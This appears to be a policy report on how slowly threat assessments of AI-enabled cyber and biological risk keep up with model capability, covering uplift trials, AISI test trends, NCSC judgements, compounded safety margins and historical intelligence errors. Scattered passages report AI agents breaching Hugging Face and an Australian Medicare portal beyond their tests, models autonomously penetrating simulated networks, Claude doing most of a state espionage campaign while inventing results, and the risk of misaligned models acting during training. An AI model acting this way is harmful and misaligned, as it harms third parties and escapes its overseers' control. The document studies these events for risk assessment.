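The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks and worked without human guidance. They had five tasks, and the main measure was how many people completed the three central ones: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

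In the AI group, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed all three, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet group. That difference is too small to mean anything. More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), though this could also have been chance. They also got further through the procedures, with a larger share reaching 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

An official who passes this on as "AI doesn't help beginners make viruses" goes well beyond the evidence, because so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but at the rates they saw, a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

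The researchers pooled all the tasks after the fact and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. This estimate is more useful to a threat analyst than "no significant difference" because it suggests that these models gave novices modest help at most, and that a very large effect on a typical task was improbable.

The estimate also applies only to the models and people in the trial. The AI group began in June 2025 with models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and GPT-5 became available only in the last few weeks of the trial. Whether later models would help more depends partly on why these didn't. The usual explanation, lack of hands-on skill, fits only part of the evidence. Growing cells requires careful technique and a trained eye, yet more than half of the internet group managed it, and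 it was the task where AI seemed to help most. In the DNA task, the models often recommended the wrong sequences and materials. Better models could correct such mistakes even if users' hands-on skill didn't improve. Hong and colleagues note that newer systems built for biology already make far fewer of these errors.

The participants may not have used the models as well as they could have, either. They had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture to a model. Trained scientists might have used the same models quite differently. On the other hand, the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work and did not require anyone to join the steps into a complete project. Success in the trial would therefore not have shown that a novice could complete such a project alone. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not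 be a suitable estimate of the worst that the most advanced models could do.

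## How far do threat assessments lag behind AI capability?

A finding may reach the analysts too late, even if it arrives with all its conditions attached. AI models keep improving while people get access to a model, test it, pass the findings to the analysts, assess the threat, clear the assessment and publish it.

### Where the time goes

According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, some outside testers now get days with a model before its release, where they used to get weeks. They often share a single connection with a cap on use. Developers grant this access voluntarily, so testers who want more time have little leverage. A shorter test produces a result sooner, but that result is more likely to understate what the model can do.

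Testers also need a test that is hard enough. AISI took five months to build Zero Energy, its better-secured simulated network, and KBY Technologies reports that models solved it the first time AISI used it. AISI could start building before the models existed, so not all of those five months count as delay. But if it had waited until its older networks became too easy, it would have been unable to measure the best models properly for five months.

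Capability results can reach ministers quickly. The ministers' April letter cited AISI's results eight days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. It also gave a doubling time of four months. AISI didn't publish its February estimate of 4.7 months until May, so ministers probably had more recent figures than the public did.

It is hard for outsiders to tell when an assessment was written and when it was cleared for release. When the minister Pat McFadden presented NCSC's assessment in May 2025, Tech Monitor quoted him as saying that the government was "declassifying an intelligence assessment". A classified version therefore came first, and officials with security clearance may have read it well before the public did.

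The evidence in a published assessment keeps ageing until the next assessment replaces it. NCSC published assessments of AI's effect on cyber attacks in January 2024, May 2025 and autumn 2026, at intervals of about 15 and 18 months. If an assessment took six months to produce and was replaced 18 months after publication, its evidence would be six months old when published and 24 months old when replaced. Halving the production time would reduce that maximum age to 21 months, while publishing twice as often instead would reduce it to 15.

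### How much can change in a year?

If something doubles every T months and the evidence about it is L months old, it has grown by a factor of 2^(L/T) since somebody measured it. AISI's two estimates of the doubling time for cyber time horizons give these factors:

| Age of the evidence | Doubling every 8 months | Doubling every 4.7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| 12 months | 2.8 | 5.9 |
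| 24 months | 8 | 34 |

An analyst who knows that the evidence is old can allow for growth, but only with a good estimate of the doubling time, T. If the analyst assumed that T was eight months when it was actually 4.7, they would underestimate growth by a factor of two after one year and by more than four after two years.

Even a small error in the doubling time, T, matters over a long delay. When AISI left out one model at a time, its 4.7-month estimate ranged from 4.1 to 5.0 months. Over 24 months, a doubling time of 4.1 months gives 58-fold growth, while one of 5.0 months gives 28-fold growth. METR's results for software tasks imply a doubling time of 4.2 months, so AISI's figure isn't peculiar to its own tests.

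A 34-fold rise in time horizon doesn't mean 34 times as many attacks or 34 times the damage. Almost 19 months passed between NCSC's May 2025 assessment and AISI's December 2026 test, which is four doublings at 4.7 months each, or a sixteenfold rise. If an attack takes an expert 20 hours, a sixteenfold rise from two hours to 32 makes it feasible, while the same rise from five minutes to 80 leaves it far out of reach. Old evidence is therefore most misleading when models are close to a level that attackers care about, and an analyst can't use the formula to find that level. Defenders also improve in the meantime, partly by using the same models.

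Many attackers also have to wait for new capabilities, because they rely on open models. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* estimates that the best open models are four to eight months behind the best closed ones. Analysts who publish three months after a test of the best closed model can still warn companies before criminals can download anything comparable, but if they take 18 months, criminals may have had such a model for a year. The wait for open models doesn't delay states that build their own models, criminals who buy illegal access to commercial ones, or an AI system acting by itself.

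### What NCSC expected

NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, published in January 2024, covered the next two years. NCSC expected AI to help attackers most with researching targets and tricking people into giving up passwords. It judged "more advanced uses" unlikely before 2025. It expected AI to give states and organised criminals minimal help with lateral movement (getting from one machine to another inside a network) and to give novices none.

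NCSC based this on the openly stated assumption that there would be no "significant breakthrough in transformative AI" in those two years, and said the assumption should be kept under review. That was good practice, but NCSC defined transformative AI only as an advanced system with a transformative impact on society, so its analysts had no clear trigger for reopening the judgement. NCSC did name one sign that attackers had learned to use AI effectively, which was a rise in the volume, complexity and impact of attacks, but analysts would see that rise only after the harm had begun.

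In its next assessment, on 7 May 2025, NCSC called fully automated advanced attacks "unlikely" because it expected that skilled attackers would "need to remain in the loop". It also warned that AI was changing fast and that "technical surprise is likely".

On the yardstick, "unlikely" puts the probability of fully automated attacks at about 30%, and "likely" puts that of a technical surprise at about 65%. If such attacks could arrive only through a technical surprise, their probability after one had happened would be 0.30 divided by 0.65, or about 46%, which NCSC would call a "realistic possibility". NCSC did not make this calculation, and many technical surprises would have nothing to do with automated attacks. Still, anyone who saw a relevant surprise after May 2025 had grounds in NCSC's wording for raising the estimate.

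AISI cut its estimate of the doubling time between November 2025 and February 2026, and Mythos Preview took over the 32-step network in April. In May, AISI reported that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's new GPT-5.5 were well above both trends. It said it could not tell whether this was an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

NCSC responded before its next formal assessment by writing an article with AISI in spring 2026. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* describes the article as exploring how AI could help defenders. It covers hardening systems, detecting and investigating attacks, and automating the response. So NCSC's staff were working closely with the testers that spring, but on defence rather than a new estimate of the threat.

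On 22 June the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US, issued a joint statement, which Mishcon de Reya's *Five Eyes on AIs* (2026) calls rare. The agencies warned that advanced models would probably increase cyber risk over the coming months, writing that "the timeline is not years, it is months" (quoted by Martin).

In December, when AISI published the Zero Energy results, NCSC's Peter Haigh wrote in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that the progress of the leading models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". According to KBY Technologies, NCSC added that cyber risk analyses from 2025 or earlier were now likely out of date. That would include any company analysis based on NCSC's own May 2025 assessment.

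NCSC therefore kept its warnings much more current than its formal assessments. But a general warning is a poor substitute for a revised probability. In the summer of 2026, a hospital's head of security could learn from NCSC that AI was advancing quickly, while the latest formal assessment still rated automated attacks "unlikely". The Five Eyes warning didn't specify how much to revise that estimate.

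NCSC's autumn 2026 assessment, *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, extends to 2028. In its annual review that November, NCSC judged it "highly likely" that criminals would use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical British infrastructure by 2028. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports another judgement, that attackers would "likely" use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale by the same date. Neither judgement answers the question from 2025, because a gang can use AI-written malware, or exploit many old flaws with AI's help, while people direct every step.

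### Was "unlikely" wrong?

If fully automated attacks happened before 2027, that alone wouldn't show that the estimate was bad, because about three in ten "unlikely" events should happen. Someone would have to check many of NCSC's estimates to find out whether they tend to be too low.

AISI's simulations can't settle the question either. Unlike the earlier networks, Zero Energy had automated protection software, but it still had no security staff. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, adds that the machines lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards, that AISI had turned off one of Windows' built-in defences, and that a mistake in the router's settings gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended. NCSC itself warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

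Real attacks are better evidence. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, which Anthropic published in November 2025, describes a group that used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and got into a small number of them. Anthropic believed the Chinese state sponsored the group. It estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work, including moving through victims' networks with stolen passwords, while people chose the targets and made perhaps four to six important decisions in each operation. Claude also overstated its findings and sometimes invented results, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

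Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025, four months after NCSC's assessment. The campaign was consistent with NCSC's judgement because skilled people were still involved, but they were doing much less than a reader of the assessment would probably have imagined. The case fits less well with NCSC's January 2024 expectation that AI would give states minimal help with lateral movement, but it doesn't refute it, since a capable state group could have done the same work by hand, more slowly.

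Later evidence from Anthropic suggests that NCSC may have underestimated how much AI would help novice attackers. NCSC had expected AI to improve their opportunistic attacks from a low base. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* reports evidence that attackers who would once have counted as unsophisticated were working at the technical level of far more capable groups. However, Anthropic sees only the misuse of its own models, and the most skilled attackers may avoid those models because Anthropic can observe their use. Its reports are therefore better evidence of what some attackers have done than of how common such attacks are.

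NCSC had called attacks using fully autonomous AI systems unlikely. On 8 July 2026, *UK Announces AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” As Frontier Model Fears Escalate* (Asokan, 2026) reported that NCSC had still not detected any, although it was worried about the pace of development. The same month, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face during a safety test.

The Hugging Face breach counts against NCSC's 2025 judgement on some readings but not others. The models attacked a real company before 2027 with no human directing them. But no hostile group was behind the attack, and NCSC was writing about what hostile groups would be able to do. The attacks NCSC reported in November 2026 don't settle the question, because those attackers used AI on old weaknesses and NCSC described the attacks as AI-assisted.

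In 2025, NCSC judged fully automated attacks unlikely because skilled people would have to stay involved. That reason has held up less well than the judgement itself. By December 2026, two models had worked out their own route through a fairly well-secured network without human help, and AISI described them forming hypotheses, running experiments and building their own tools. At least where nobody is monitoring the network, the best models no longer need a skilled attacker involved. An analyst who reused the 2025 judgement would need a different reason for it, such as the difficulty of avoiding detection.

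The delay may have made little difference to what companies should have done. KBY Technologies points out that most of NCSC's December advice was not new. The main change was that NCSC now asks companies to install security updates on internet-facing systems within hours rather than days. A company that had acted on the 2025 assessment would have been doing the right things, though perhaps too slowly.

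### When nobody tells the analysts

Analysts can't assess an incident they haven't heard about. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government learned of it only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

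The Medicare breach had therefore already happened when NCSC said in July that it had detected no attacks by fully autonomous AI. The Australian government, a Five Eyes partner, didn't know about the breach, so NCSC probably didn't either. The breach might not have met NCSC's definition of an attack, but its analysts would surely have wanted to consider it. Faster assessment would not have helped them. OpenAI may also have taken some of the three months to notice the breach, in which case a stricter duty to report would have removed only part of the delay.

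AISI was much quicker to disclose an incident of its own. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems and contained the problem within about an hour. AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, disclosed that agents had acted against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs of one test. A company may have better reasons than AISI to delay a public announcement, such as a flaw that it needs to fix before criminals learn of it. But these are much weaker reasons for not privately telling the government whose system was breached.

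The release date is also too late a starting point for measuring the lag when AI systems cause harm by themselves. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing company Apollo Research, argued after the Hugging Face breach that a misaligned model, meaning one whose aims conflict with its developer's, could do damage during training or internal tests. Some evaluators therefore want outside testing to begin during training. Analysts who assess only publicly available models may miss the period when this danger first appears.

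### The case for waiting

Slower assessment has the advantage of filtering out noise. Test results fluctuate, especially when they rest on ten attempts, and a striking result from one model may not hold for the next. If NCSC had rewritten its assessment whenever AISI revised its view of the trend, it would have published three versions between November 2025 and May 2026. Companies can't redesign their defences every three months, and they may stop listening to an agency that keeps changing its assessment.

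Waiting for a second test result reduces false alarms but misses more real leaps in capability. Suppose a single test gives a false alarm 20% of the time when nothing has really changed, and misses 20% of real leaps. If analysts wait for a second, independent result and act only when both are alarming, false alarms fall to 4%, but they miss 36% of the leaps. If the second result takes two months, the time horizon meanwhile grows by about a third at AISI's faster rate. That tradeoff is often reasonable. An 18-month wait is much harder to defend this way, because the horizon would grow fourteenfold and a few months are usually enough to repeat a test.

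Waiting also doesn't correct errors that all the tests share. AISI could run models against an undefended network a thousand times and still not learn how they would fare against a good security team. It would need a different kind of test for that, and such tests can be slow. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, for example, produced much better evidence than written biology tests, and gave governments a reason not to treat high scores on those tests as proof that novices could make a virus. But the results came out in February 2026, eight months after the participants began work, and by then the leading developers had released better models than those in the trial.

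In the cyber case, AISI's successive results all pointed the same way, so NCSC would not have avoided a false alarm by waiting a long time. Nobody could have known that in November 2025, when AISI's best estimate was eight months.

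## How is uncertainty counted twice, or not at all?

Testers are unsure how fast AI is improving, and the analysts who use their results are also unsure about attackers and defences. Someone has to allow for both kinds of uncertainty before a minister or a company decides how much protection to buy. When several organisations contribute to one estimate, each may add a safety margin, or each may leave it to the others. They can also count the same evidence twice, or treat two estimates that share a weakness as independent checks.

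### Margins on top of margins

In an invented example, a government wants to know what AI-assisted attacks might cost its hospitals in a year. One team estimates how many attacks a typical gang could carry out, another estimates how many gangs will try, and a third estimates the cost of each attack. An official then multiplies the three estimates.

To be careful, each team passes on its 95th percentile, a figure with only a 5% chance of being too low. The official tells the minister that the total also has a 5% chance of being too low. If the three quantities are independent, the real chance is about 0.2%, because they would rarely all be so high in the same year.

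This calculation assumes that each quantity is lognormal, meaning its logarithm follows a bell curve, and that all three have the same standard deviation, s, on the log scale. The 95th percentile of a bell curve is 1.645 standard deviations above its middle. Multiplying quantities means adding their logarithms, so the official's total is 3 × 1.645s, or 4.93s, above the middle. But the standard deviation of the total is √3 × s, or 1.73s, because independent errors partly cancel. The official's total is therefore 4.93 / 1.73 = 2.85 standard deviations above the middle, which is about the 99.8th percentile. With two teams, the same method gives 2.33 standard deviations, or the 99th percentile.

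The error in pounds depends on s. If s is 1, the official's total is e^4.93, or about 139 times the median. The true 95th percentile is e^2.85, or about 17 times the median, so the official's figure is eight times too high. If the median cost is £10 million, the minister hears £1.4 billion instead of the correct £170 million.

| Teams | Where the total falls | How many times too high, if s is 1 | What each team should have passed on |
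|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95th percentile | 1 | 95th percentile |
| 2 | 99th | 2.6 | 88th |
| 3 | 99.8th | 8 | 83rd |
| 5 | 99.99th | 94 | 77th |

A team can't choose the right percentile unless it knows how many others are adding margins. The official may add another margin by entering the total in a national risk register, where planners already work from a reasonable worst-case scenario.

Scientists are often cautious in the opposite direction and report only what they have firmly shown. If the three teams each passed on its 5th-percentile estimate, the minister would hear that attacks might cost the hospitals £72,000.

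### The argument over cautious estimates

American researchers studied this problem in chemical regulation. *A Note on Compounded Conservatism* (Bogen, 1994) describes the general rule that when assessors multiply upper percentiles of several independent quantities, the result is a more extreme percentile than any they started with.

*The Perils of Prudence* (Nichols and Zeckhauser, 1986) criticised the EPA for choosing the high estimate at almost every step of a cancer assessment. If assessors set each of five independent factors at twice its expected value, they overstate the expected risk by a factor of 32. When analysts tried two values for each of three factors in the risk from perchloroethylene, a dry-cleaning fluid, their highest estimate was 35,000 times their lowest. The EPA's usual procedure would have picked a figure at the top of that range.

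Nichols and Zeckhauser worried most that assessors would overstate some risks more than others. Suppose chemical A is twice as dangerous as chemical B, but assessors overstate A's risk twofold and B's tenfold. B then looks two and a half times as dangerous as A, and a regulator may ban B even though it is safer. Assessors tend to overstate a risk more when they know less about it. A government comparing AI threats could make the same mistake and spend too much on whichever threat its analysts understood least.

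They also expected officials to notice the padding and start discounting the estimates. That creates a new problem, because an official who divides every estimate by ten will also divide the ones that nobody padded.

In 1993, Burmaster and Harris made a similar complaint about Superfund, the American programme for cleaning up contaminated land. The EPA had decided that no more than 5–10% of the people who might be exposed should face a risk above its goal. In *The magnitude of compounding conservatisms in Superfund risk assessments*, they argued that the agency's own guidance combined so many cautious assumptions that clean-ups would have to protect people far more than that limit required.

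Some regulators rejected the criticism. The Cato Institute's *Risk Assessment at OSHA* reproduces a letter, written in reply to Nichols and Zeckhauser, which said that OSHA relied on best estimates rather than upper bounds. If so, readers would need to check whether each figure was a best estimate or an upper bound before comparing OSHA's figures with the EPA's.

Finkel defends caution more fully in *Has Risk Assessment Become Too Conservative?*. He accepts that multiplying five cautious estimates gives a result with much less than a 5% chance of being too low. But many of the quantities are skewed, with a few very high values that matter a great deal. In a sample of 5,000 Pennsylvania homes, the average level of radon, a radioactive gas, was about 10 units, although only about a fifth of homes were above 10. The invented hospital costs are skewed in the same way. Their average is £45 million,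 four and a half times the median and at about the 81st percentile. An official who reported the median as a "best estimate" would badly understate the average loss. But the stacked figure of £1.4 billion is still about 31 times the average.

Finkel also pointed out that assessors often ignored indirect exposure, such as breathing in chemicals that evaporate from a hot shower, and assumed that everyone was equally susceptible. A margin in one part of an assessment may make up for an omission in another. The EPA had cut its estimate for the solvent methylene chloride by a factor of nine. According to an analysis Finkel described, a true 95th percentile might have required raising the estimate by half instead.

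Experts also tend to be too confident in their ranges, which is another reason to keep some margin. Shlyakhter (1994), in *An Improved Framework for Uncertainty Analysis*, measured this overconfidence using past physical measurements and past population and energy projections. If the three hospital teams thought that s was 1 when it was really 1.73, the official's stacked total would be the correct 95th percentile, but only because the two errors happened to cancel.

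The two sides agreed more than their titles suggest. Nichols and Zeckhauser wanted assessors to report a range of estimates, with the probability of each, and policy makers to act on the average. Finkel also wanted assessors to describe the whole range, but would let policy makers choose openly how cautious to be. For AI threats, a minister might reasonably pay extra to prevent an attack that closed many hospitals at once. Nichols and Zeckhauser doubted that such disasters deserve extra weight, but sensibly advised anyone who disagreed to spend more on preventing them without changing their estimated probability.

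### One test, several warnings

Analysts can also become too confident by using the same evidence twice. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20% chance that a new AI model could take over a typical company's network. The analyst then receives a test report with a likelihood ratio of 4, meaning such a report would be four times as probable if the model could do this as if it could not.

The analyst starts with odds of 1 to 4 and multiplies them by 4, which gives 1 to 1, or 50%. A second analyst, at another agency, reads this 50% judgement and then the test report. Thinking that the report is new evidence, the second analyst multiplies the odds by 4 again and gets 4 to 1, or 80%. A third who did the same would reach 94%. The right answer is still 50%, because there has been no new evidence since the first analyst finished.

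The British response to Mythos Preview shows how easily this could happen. Kendall and Jarvis relied on AISI's test, as did Black in *Letter to operators of an essential service*, and Computer Weekly reported the finding. In July 2026, economists at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, relied on AISI for their figures on what the models could do (Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues, 2026, *A Mythos moment?*). The same month, the governor of the Bank of England cited AISI's test of GPT-5.5 in a letter to a parliamentary committee (Bailey, 2026, *Letter from the Governor to Dame Meg Hillier*).

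A bank's head of security who read all of these might count them as separate official warnings, though much of the evidence about the models' abilities came from one institute. None of the officials and economists gave a probability that anyone could check for double counting, and some added new evidence. Aldasoro and colleagues noted that the number of critical software flaws published each day rose from about 10 in 2022–25 to almost 20 after 1 April 2026, though they warned that AI was not the only possible cause. Bailey drew on information from supervisors' contact with banks, much of which the Bank can't publish. He also included AISI's warning about well-defended targets.

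Readers can trace the evidence in these documents because the writers named it. But when the FCA (which regulates financial firms' conduct), the Bank of England and the Treasury wrote in a joint statement in May that the best models already exceeded what a skilled practitioner could achieve, they named no test. An analyst who had already read AISI's results couldn't tell whether the statement relied on them or on new evidence. Classified assessments create the same problem because an agency may hide its sources even from other officials. American intelligence agencies similarly built judgements on other judgements in their 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons.

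A second report often adds some new evidence. AISI ran Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 on the same expert-level hacking tasks, and Aldasoro and colleagues give their success rates as 68.6% and 71.4%. The GPT-5.5 result showed that a second company could build such a model, but it added little evidence about how well the tasks represent real attacks. An analyst estimating whether AI could take over a typical company's network might therefore give the second result a likelihood ratio of 1.5 instead of 4, which would raise the probability from 50% to 60% instead of 80%. Ignoring the second result would also be a mistake, but a smaller one than counting it in full.

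### Estimates that share their errors

Averaging two forecasts usually reduces the error, but not by much if the forecasters tend to make the same mistakes. If each forecast has variance v and the correlation between their errors is r, the variance of the average is:

(v + v + 2rv) / 4 = v(1 + r) / 2

With independent forecasts, r is 0 and half the variance remains. With a correlation of 0.8, 90% remains.

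Suppose two forecasters each estimate when AI will be able to carry out some attack unaided, with a standard deviation of 12 months. An analyst who treats their errors as independent will give the average of the two estimates a standard deviation of 8.5 months. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the correct figure is 11.4 months, and the analyst's "90%" range would contain the true date only 78% of the time.

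An analyst who wrongly assumes that forecasters are independent becomes more overconfident as forecasters are added. With ten forecasters and the same correlation, 82% of the original variance remains, but the analyst would expect only 10%. The analyst's "90%" range would then contain the true date about 43% of the time. No number of forecasters could bring the variance below 80% of the original.

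Nobody has measured this correlation for AI forecasts, and 0.8 is only an illustration. But there are good reasons to expect a high correlation. AISI and METR found similar doubling times using different tasks, but both tested leading models from the same period and measured tasks by how long they take people. If progress slows because companies run short of money or computing power, forecasts that extend these trends will be wrong in the same direction.

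Correlation also reduces the overestimate from stacking margins. In the hospital example, a much stronger AI model might let each gang attack more often, bring in more gangs and make each attack more damaging. If the correlation between each pair of factors on the log scale is 0.8, the true 95th percentile is about £990 million, compared with £170 million if the factors are independent. The stacked figure of £1.4 billion is then only 40% too high, while an official who tried to correct the stacking by assuming independence would get a figure nearly six times too low.

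Simulating the whole distribution of possible outcomes, a common remedy, has a serious weakness. *Conservative Uncertainty Propagation in Environmental Risk Assessments* (1995) warned that such a simulation can give overly optimistic results if analysts don't know how the quantities are correlated. The teams therefore need to exchange their ranges and also discuss what could make all their estimates wrong at once.

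### When the range disappears

Officials can lose uncertainty by reducing a forecast to a single date. Suppose a forecaster estimates in December 2026 that AI has a 20% chance of gaining some dangerous ability within two years and a 50% chance by December 2029. An official listing threats for the next two years sees only "2029" and leaves this one out, despite the 20% chance that it arrives in that period.

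The official has treated a one-in-five chance as zero. How much harm this does depends on how long it takes to prepare. If the forecaster's uncertainty about the waiting time is lognormal and hospitals need 18 months to improve their defences, starting now leaves about an 8% chance that the ability arrives before they finish. If they wait a year, until December 2029 falls inside the two-year window, the same forecast gives a chance of about 35%.

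A range can cover one source of uncertainty and leave out a bigger one. Aldasoro and colleagues estimate that a full attack uses about 100 million tokens and would cost $5,000–$10,000 with Mythos Preview, depending on the mix of tokens. AISI set the same token limit for each attempt on its simulated network, and in April the model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. At the midpoint of $7,500 an attempt, a successful takeover would cost $25,000 on average. With only ten attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 65%, which would put the average cost of a success between about $11,000 and $112,000, before allowing for defenders.

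Sometimes every organisation knows that an estimate needs a margin, but each assumes that another will add it or already has. Testers may report their central estimate because they expect analysts to allow for future progress, while the analysts may assume that the testers, who know the models best, have already done so. If all three hospital teams pass on medians for this reason, the minister hears £10 million, and there is an even chance that the true cost will be higher. From the same evidence, the minister could hear £10 million, £170 million or £1.4 billion, depending only on who added a margin.

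Organisations can divide the responsibility openly. *The evolution of climate change guidance for fluvial flood risk management* (Reynard, Kay and colleagues, 2017) describes an English river where engineers couldn't afford to raise the flood defences because that meant raising a railway line too. The planners accepted that the defences, which protected against a 1-in-200-year flood, would protect only against a 1-in-65-year flood after 50 years. They proposed measures to limit the damage and negotiated with Network Rail, which runs the railway, over precautions it could take, such as raising the track if it did major rebuilding anyway. The arrangement was sensible, but part of the safety margin depended on work that Network Rail might never do.

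### The cascade of uncertainty

Climate planners have long passed uncertain findings along a chain of experts. *Robust adaptation to climate change* (Wilby and Dessai, 2010) depicts this chain as a "cascade of uncertainty". It starts with how society might develop, passes through greenhouse gas emissions, global climate models, regional scenarios, models of impacts such as floods, and local effects, and ends with a decision about how to adapt. Each group of experts takes on the previous group's range of uncertainty and adds its own.

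Suppose each of six steps could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. If the errors are independent, the final estimate could be wrong by a factor of about 5.5, but a planner who takes the worst value at every step gets a factor of 64.

Making results more detailed can also add uncertainty. *From regional climate models to usable information* gives the example of Swiss climate scenarios. Scientists have to process the results of global models further to give local planners the detail they need, which corrects some errors but introduces new ones. A hospital that asked for its own AI threat estimate, instead of a national one, would face the same tradeoff.

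A wide range doesn't always prevent a good decision. Smith and Stern (2011) point out that a large uncertainty in one link may prove critical or irrelevant once people work through its consequences. A hospital should fix flaws that criminals already exploit, whether AI capabilities double every four months or every eight. Climate Lab Book's *The cascade of uncertainty in climate projections* notes that Wilby and Dessai recommended looking for such "no-regret" options.

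Planners often reduce a range of projections to a single one. In *Lost in Projection*, Curran, Hardaway and Logan (2026) reviewed 39 climate risk assessments, nearly all from coastal places, to see how they treated sea-level rise. They consider sea-level rise deeply uncertain, meaning that experts can't agree on the probabilities. Planners acknowledged this somewhere in 54% of the assessments. But of the 24 decisions and recommendations that Curran and colleagues examined, planners based 17 (71%) on a single projection and kept the deep uncertainty in only two.

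Planners often chose a high scenario as a precaution. Curran and colleagues object that even the high scenarios leave out tipping points and failures that spread between systems. A planner who uses one may spend too much on protection against ordinary outcomes and still be unprepared for extreme ones.

The 71% figure probably overstates the problem, because someone building a sea wall can consider the whole range of projections but still has to choose one height. Under the guidance for southeast Florida, planners were to weigh an asset's cost and adaptability and then select a value from a range. Curran and colleagues counted this as using a single projection. Their sample was also small and included only documents in English.

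English flood planners have tried both a single number and a range. From 2001, guidance told them to test flood defences against a 20% increase in peak river flows over 50 years. The first evidence for this figure came from two river catchments, the Thames and the Severn, and a later study of ten catchments seemed to confirm that it was fairly cautious. Reynard and colleagues' research programme then modelled 154 catchments and combined the results with thousands of climate projections. For the 2050s, the middle estimate was between 15% and 25% in every English region. The 20% that planners had treated as cautious was close to the middle of the range, and in South East England the 90th percentile was 50%.

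The Environment Agency replaced the single number with several percentiles for each region and period. For South East England in the 2080s, the increase ranged from 5% at the 10th percentile to 105% at the 90th. Planners could choose a margin once, at the end, according to what they were protecting. Under the guidance, they were to use the upper figure for essential infrastructure in a high-risk area and could use a lower one for ordinary projects.

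The change was costly because the agency's existing flood maps used the old 20%, so developers and councils had to do new modelling. Many also found it hard to decide which percentile to use. The percentiles describe the spread of the projections, which may be narrower than the real uncertainty. The labels are also easy to confuse, because the "upper" allowance in 2016 was the 90th percentile, but the "upper end" allowance in the Environment Agency's current *Flood risk assessments* guidance is the 95th.

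## What does the record of intelligence analysis show?

Intelligence agencies have long had to judge danger from uncertain evidence about weapons. Governments have declassified some of these judgements, so historians can compare a few old forecasts with what the other side had. These cases show how analysts make mistakes but not how often, because governments rarely order an inquiry into a good estimate.

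### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a weapon that could reach the United States. That November, American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviets could have 500 by the end of 1962, or a year earlier with a crash programme. The United States planned to have 65 by 1961. American politicians called the difference the missile gap.

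Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA collection of essays and documents, reprints a chapter in which the journalist Fred Kaplan traces the figure of 500 to an earlier mistake. At a Moscow air show in 1955, American officers counted 28 new long-range bombers. Air Force analysts assumed that the Soviets had built about twice that many, and the agencies forecast that there would be 500 within a few years. CIA economists then studied the planes' tail numbers and worked out that the factory was making bombers in batches of five, not ten. This discredited the bomber forecast, but according to Kaplan, the Air Force reused the figure of 500 as a forecast for ICBMs.

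By August 1960 the agencies disagreed so much that they set out three separate forecasts. The State Department Office of the Historian's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965* gives their figures for mid-1963, and the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) gives those for mid-1961. The September 1961 figures come from the Office of the Historian's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). The actual numbers come from later analysis of the whole Soviet programme.

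| Estimate | Launchers in 1961 | Launchers in mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| Air Force, August 1960 | 200 | 700 |
| CIA, August 1960 | 150 | 400 |
| Army and Navy, August 1960 | 50 | 200 |
| Air Force, September 1961 | about 50 | about 250 |
| Joint estimate, September 1961 | 10–25 | 75–125 |
| Actual number | 4 | 91 |

The order of the 1960 forecasts matches the agencies' interests. The Air Force gave the highest figures. A large Soviet missile force would justify a large American one, which the Air Force would run. The Army and Navy, which competed with the Air Force for money, gave the lowest figures. The CIA, which had no missiles to buy, gave figures in between.

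But self-interest explains the differences between the agencies' forecasts much better than it explains the error they shared. The Air Force's forecast for mid-1961 was too high by a factor of 50, the CIA's by 37, and the Army and Navy's by 12. If the Air Force had set its self-interest aside and adopted the CIA's figure, it would still have been badly wrong. Self-interest may explain more of the error for mid-1963, when the Air Force's forecast was too high by a factor of almost eight and the CIA's by just over four.

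The agencies were right that the missile the Soviets were testing worked, but they wrongly assumed that the Soviets would deploy it widely. The missile was powerful and reliable, but crews couldn't keep it fueled for long, and it needed enormous support facilities. In September 1961 the agencies concluded that Soviet leaders had probably decided in about 1958 to build only a few and wait for a better design.

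There had been signs of this. An expert panel advising the CIA expected the Soviets to carry out 20 to 30 more tests between November 1958 and July 1959, but by late August they had carried out only 15. CIA analysts calculated that a programme of the forecast size might need up to 500,000 construction workers, but found no trace of such an effort. In April 1960 a joint group finished reviewing about 95 suspected launch sites and could confirm only the known test range. The group had needed the Air Force's list of suspected sites, but the Air Force at first withheld the evidence behind it. The chairman of the joint committee, himself an Air Force colonel, had to request that evidence formally.

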